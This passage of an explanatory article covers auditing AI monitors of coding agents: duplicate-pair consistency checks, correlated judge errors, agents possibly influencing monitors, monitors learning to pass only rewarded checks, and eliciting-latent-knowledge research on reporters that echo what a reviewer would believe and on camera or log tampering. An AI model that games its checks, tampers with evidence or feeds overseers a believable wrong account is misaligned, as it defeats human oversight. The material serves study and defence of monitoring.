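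Using a second monitor for the copy can also lower the correlation, but the choice of model matters. In Apollo's study, the scoring errors of Claude models correlated with one another at up to 0.78, and those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 correlated at 0.76. Two yes-or-no monitors that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would disagree on about 70 of 1,000 records if their errors had a correlation of 0.78, and on 224 if the correlation were 0.3. Judges from different companies can still share many errors, so an auditor should measure the correlation on labelled cases where possible.

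### Signs of gaming

Honest errors and gaming produce violations that look the same, but where the violations occur can give an auditor some evidence about the cause. Suppose monitor Y's 32 disagreements come from four agents with 250 duplicate pairs each. By chance, each agent would have about eight. If the disagreements were independent, the odds against some agent having 20 or more by chance would be about 30,000 to 1.

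The agent might be influencing the monitor, but there are also innocent explanations. Its work may be harder to judge, its logs may be longer, or it may be the same model as the monitor. In Khullar's study, most shifts made a model's own action look better, and large reversals in that direction were five to ten times as common as those that made it look worse. Even a one-sided pattern that favours one agent can therefore come from a bias that nobody designed.

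The auditor can test for this bias by moving the agent's actions into new conversations and having the monitor judge them again. Changing the agent's name in the log may not be enough, because Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something had little effect. The bias depended on whether the action appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. If the violations still cluster after the move, the auditor can compare the agent with others doing similar work.

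Another sign of gaming is a gap between the checks that the developers used in training and held-out checks. Suppose the developers trained the monitor to give exact copies the same verdict, and the auditor also tests copies with their facts in a different order. The monitor disagrees with itself on 1 per cent of the exact copies and 8 per cent of the reordered ones. The reordered copies may simply be harder, so the auditor should run the version of the monitor from before the training as well:

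| Earlier version: exact copies | Earlier version: reordered copies | Likely explanation for 1% and 8% now |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | Training halved both rates, and reordered copies are harder |
| 8% | 8% | Training improved only the check it rewarded |

In the second case, the monitor has learned to pass the check without becoming more consistent in general. Ordinary training can cause this without anyone intending it, as it did when the patch to ArbitrageForecaster fixed one check and made others worse. Either way, the result on exact copies is no longer good evidence about the monitor. Results on the reordered copies will also stop being good evidence if the developers start tuning against them, so the auditor needs a supply of new checks.

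### Reporting what a reviewer would believe

A monitor could pass every check in this audit, including the held-out ones, and still be badly wrong. The argument for this comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" answers by putting the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what it predicts a person watching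 the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video would mislead the person, for example because a thief has tampered with the camera.

A monitor of coding agents could resemble either reporter. It may see the same log as a human reviewer but understand the code better. Suppose A deleted the table, but the log would lead a careful reviewer to blame B. A monitor that reports what the reviewer would believe answers no for verdicts 1, 2 and 3 and yes for verdict 6. All four answers are wrong, but they violate no constraints because they could all be true together. Huang and Deng proved that checks on a language model's report of a single result have a similar limit.

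Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing reporters for inconsistency across inputs. For example, a person could compare two nearly identical cases, with tampering that is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions the tampering only in the obvious case is probably simulating a human. But a better simulator could anticipate such comparisons and give answers that look consistent to the people making them. The researchers suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also think it could be easy to carry out, since the work required depends mostly on how people understand the world and not on how complicated the predictor is. They describe this argument as "very far from watertight".

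Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a mathematical version of the problem. They consider an idealized system that earns reward whenever its answer matches an evaluator's best guess, and they prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the most reward possible in all circumstances will copy the evaluator's beliefs, including the mistakes.
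- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that copies the evaluator, unless something other than its performance in training favours an honest one.

One of their examples is a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, the model could learn either to find flaws or to predict what the engineer would say. A model that learned the first will give different answers from one that learned the second when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

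The first result is relevant to monitors because their labels usually contain some mistakes. Apollo's labelling process differed from its staff's judgement in 1 of the 100 cases they reviewed, and METR's expected error rate is higher. If developers trained a monitor on such labels and the mistakes followed a pattern, the monitor would earn more reward by copying the mistakes than by being right. But real monitors are far from the ideal systems in the proof, and a pattern in 1 per cent of the labels may be too weak for them to learn. The second result shows only that training can go wrong, not how often it will.

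### Replies to the argument

One reply is that faking consistency may be harder than being honest. If the auditor chooses groups of cases at random, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across a vast number of possible comparisons, while an honest one only has to report what it knows. Christiano and colleagues hoped that honesty might therefore require less computation, so that a penalty on computation would favour it, but they could not show that this holds in general.

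In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the three researchers' work, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to test whether a reporter's answers change smoothly. A thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until the movement is too fast for the camera to record. An honest reporter gives similar answers throughout, while a human simulator suddenly changes its answer when the movement becomes invisible. An auditor could test a coding monitor similarly, by making the evidence of a known harm gradually less visible to a reviewer. The center objects that using this idea in training requires a way to measure how much the world has changed, and small changes inside a model can stand for large changes in the world, as when someone adds the word "not" to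 a sentence.

Another reply is to give the reviewer more evidence. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* suggests installing so many separate sensors that deceiving all of them is harder than doing the task properly. A company could likewise keep database and network records that its agents can't alter. The reviewer would then be less likely to be misled by a log, but the center worries about relying on a balance of power between capable AI systems and the people who protect the sensors.

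The center prefers to examine the model's internal activity. Ordinary sensor readings agree because they describe the same world, while faked readings agree because someone designed them to. If these two causes leave different traces in that activity, software might be able to tell them apart. The author estimates about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of this idea is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

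A test for prime numbers shows why this could fail. If n is prime, then aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n, for every whole number a. Nearly all composite numbers fail this test for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Repeating the test with new values of a will never expose it, just as adding more duplicate pairs will never expose a monitor that always repeats its mistakes. Mathematicians later found tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but nobody knows whether a better test always exists for telling real readings from faked ones.

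Looking inside models has some experimental support. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple classifiers could usually recover the correct answer from a model's internal activity, even when the model's own answer was wrong.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results in harder conditions. It tests several methods that use no labels from the task itself. Some of these look for a signal inside the model that gives opposite answers to a statement and its denial. Truth satisfies this consistency constraint, but so do many other properties of a statement. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem reduced most methods'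 accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to identify factually correct statements, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

They also tested these methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. Because real logs are mostly harmless, 99 or 100 per cent of the sequences in their training sets were safe. One method, which had learned from labelled examples of a much easier task, ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87 per cent of the time with a large model, but only 67 per cent with a small one. No other method exceeded 75 per cent. Canavan and colleagues warn that, without correct labels, such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

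### The cost compared with labelling a sample

The company could skip the consistency checks and have people label a random sample of sessions instead. Apollo's prices suggest roughly what the checks would cost. A single score costs about $0.04 with Gemini 3 Flash, $0.19 with Claude Sonnet 5, and $0.89 with a panel of three leading models. Judging both copies in 1,000 duplicate pairs would cost $80, $380 or $1,780, or half that if the company already has a verdict on one copy in each pair.

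Human labels are more expensive. If a reviewer takes half an hour per session and costs $100 an hour, each label costs $50. The table uses this price for monitors X and Y and counts each disagreement as one review.

| | Monitor X (5% errors) | Monitor Y (20% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing every disagreement | $4,750 | $1,600 |
| Errors this finds | 95 of 100 | 32 of 400 |
| Errors expected in 50 random verdicts ($2,500) | 2.5 | 10 |

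The consistency audit is much more efficient than random sampling for finding individual errors. Every disagreement contains exactly one wrong verdict, while a reviewer who picked verdicts at random would need to label about 20 to find one of X's errors and about five to find one of Y's.

The random sample is far better for estimating the error rate than the 1,000 duplicate pairs, which ranked the two monitors in the wrong order. If the auditor labels 50 verdicts from each monitor and rejects any monitor with six or more errors, the chance of rejecting X is about 4 per cent and the chance of accepting Y is about 5 per cent.

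Imperfect labels would shrink the measured difference between X and Y but not reverse it. If 6 per cent of the labels were wrong, independently of the monitor's errors, X would appear to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time and Y about 24 per cent.

A random sample works poorly when serious harm is rare. If one session in 1,000 contains a harmful act, there is a 95 per cent chance that a sample of 50 contains none, so auditors would learn almost nothing from it about how many such acts the monitor misses. Consistency checks can cover every session, but they will not detect a harm that the monitor misses every time. Planted failures test for such misses better, although GovAI points out that they are informative only if they resemble real attacks.

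The duplicate test complements labelling by showing where labels are most useful. After reviewing the disagreements, the auditor can label a random sample of the pairs that agree. Both verdicts are wrong in about 19 per cent of Y's agreeing pairs, but in only 0.3 per cent of X's. Labelling 15 of these pairs, for $750, would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error by Y and a 4 per cent chance of finding one by X.

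These calculations assume that the reviewer can tell what happened. If the log makes it look as if B deleted the table when A did, the reviewer's label will be wrong in the same way as the monitor's verdicts, and reviewing more sessions won't reveal the error. To find it, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the log, such as the database's record of which account deleted the table.
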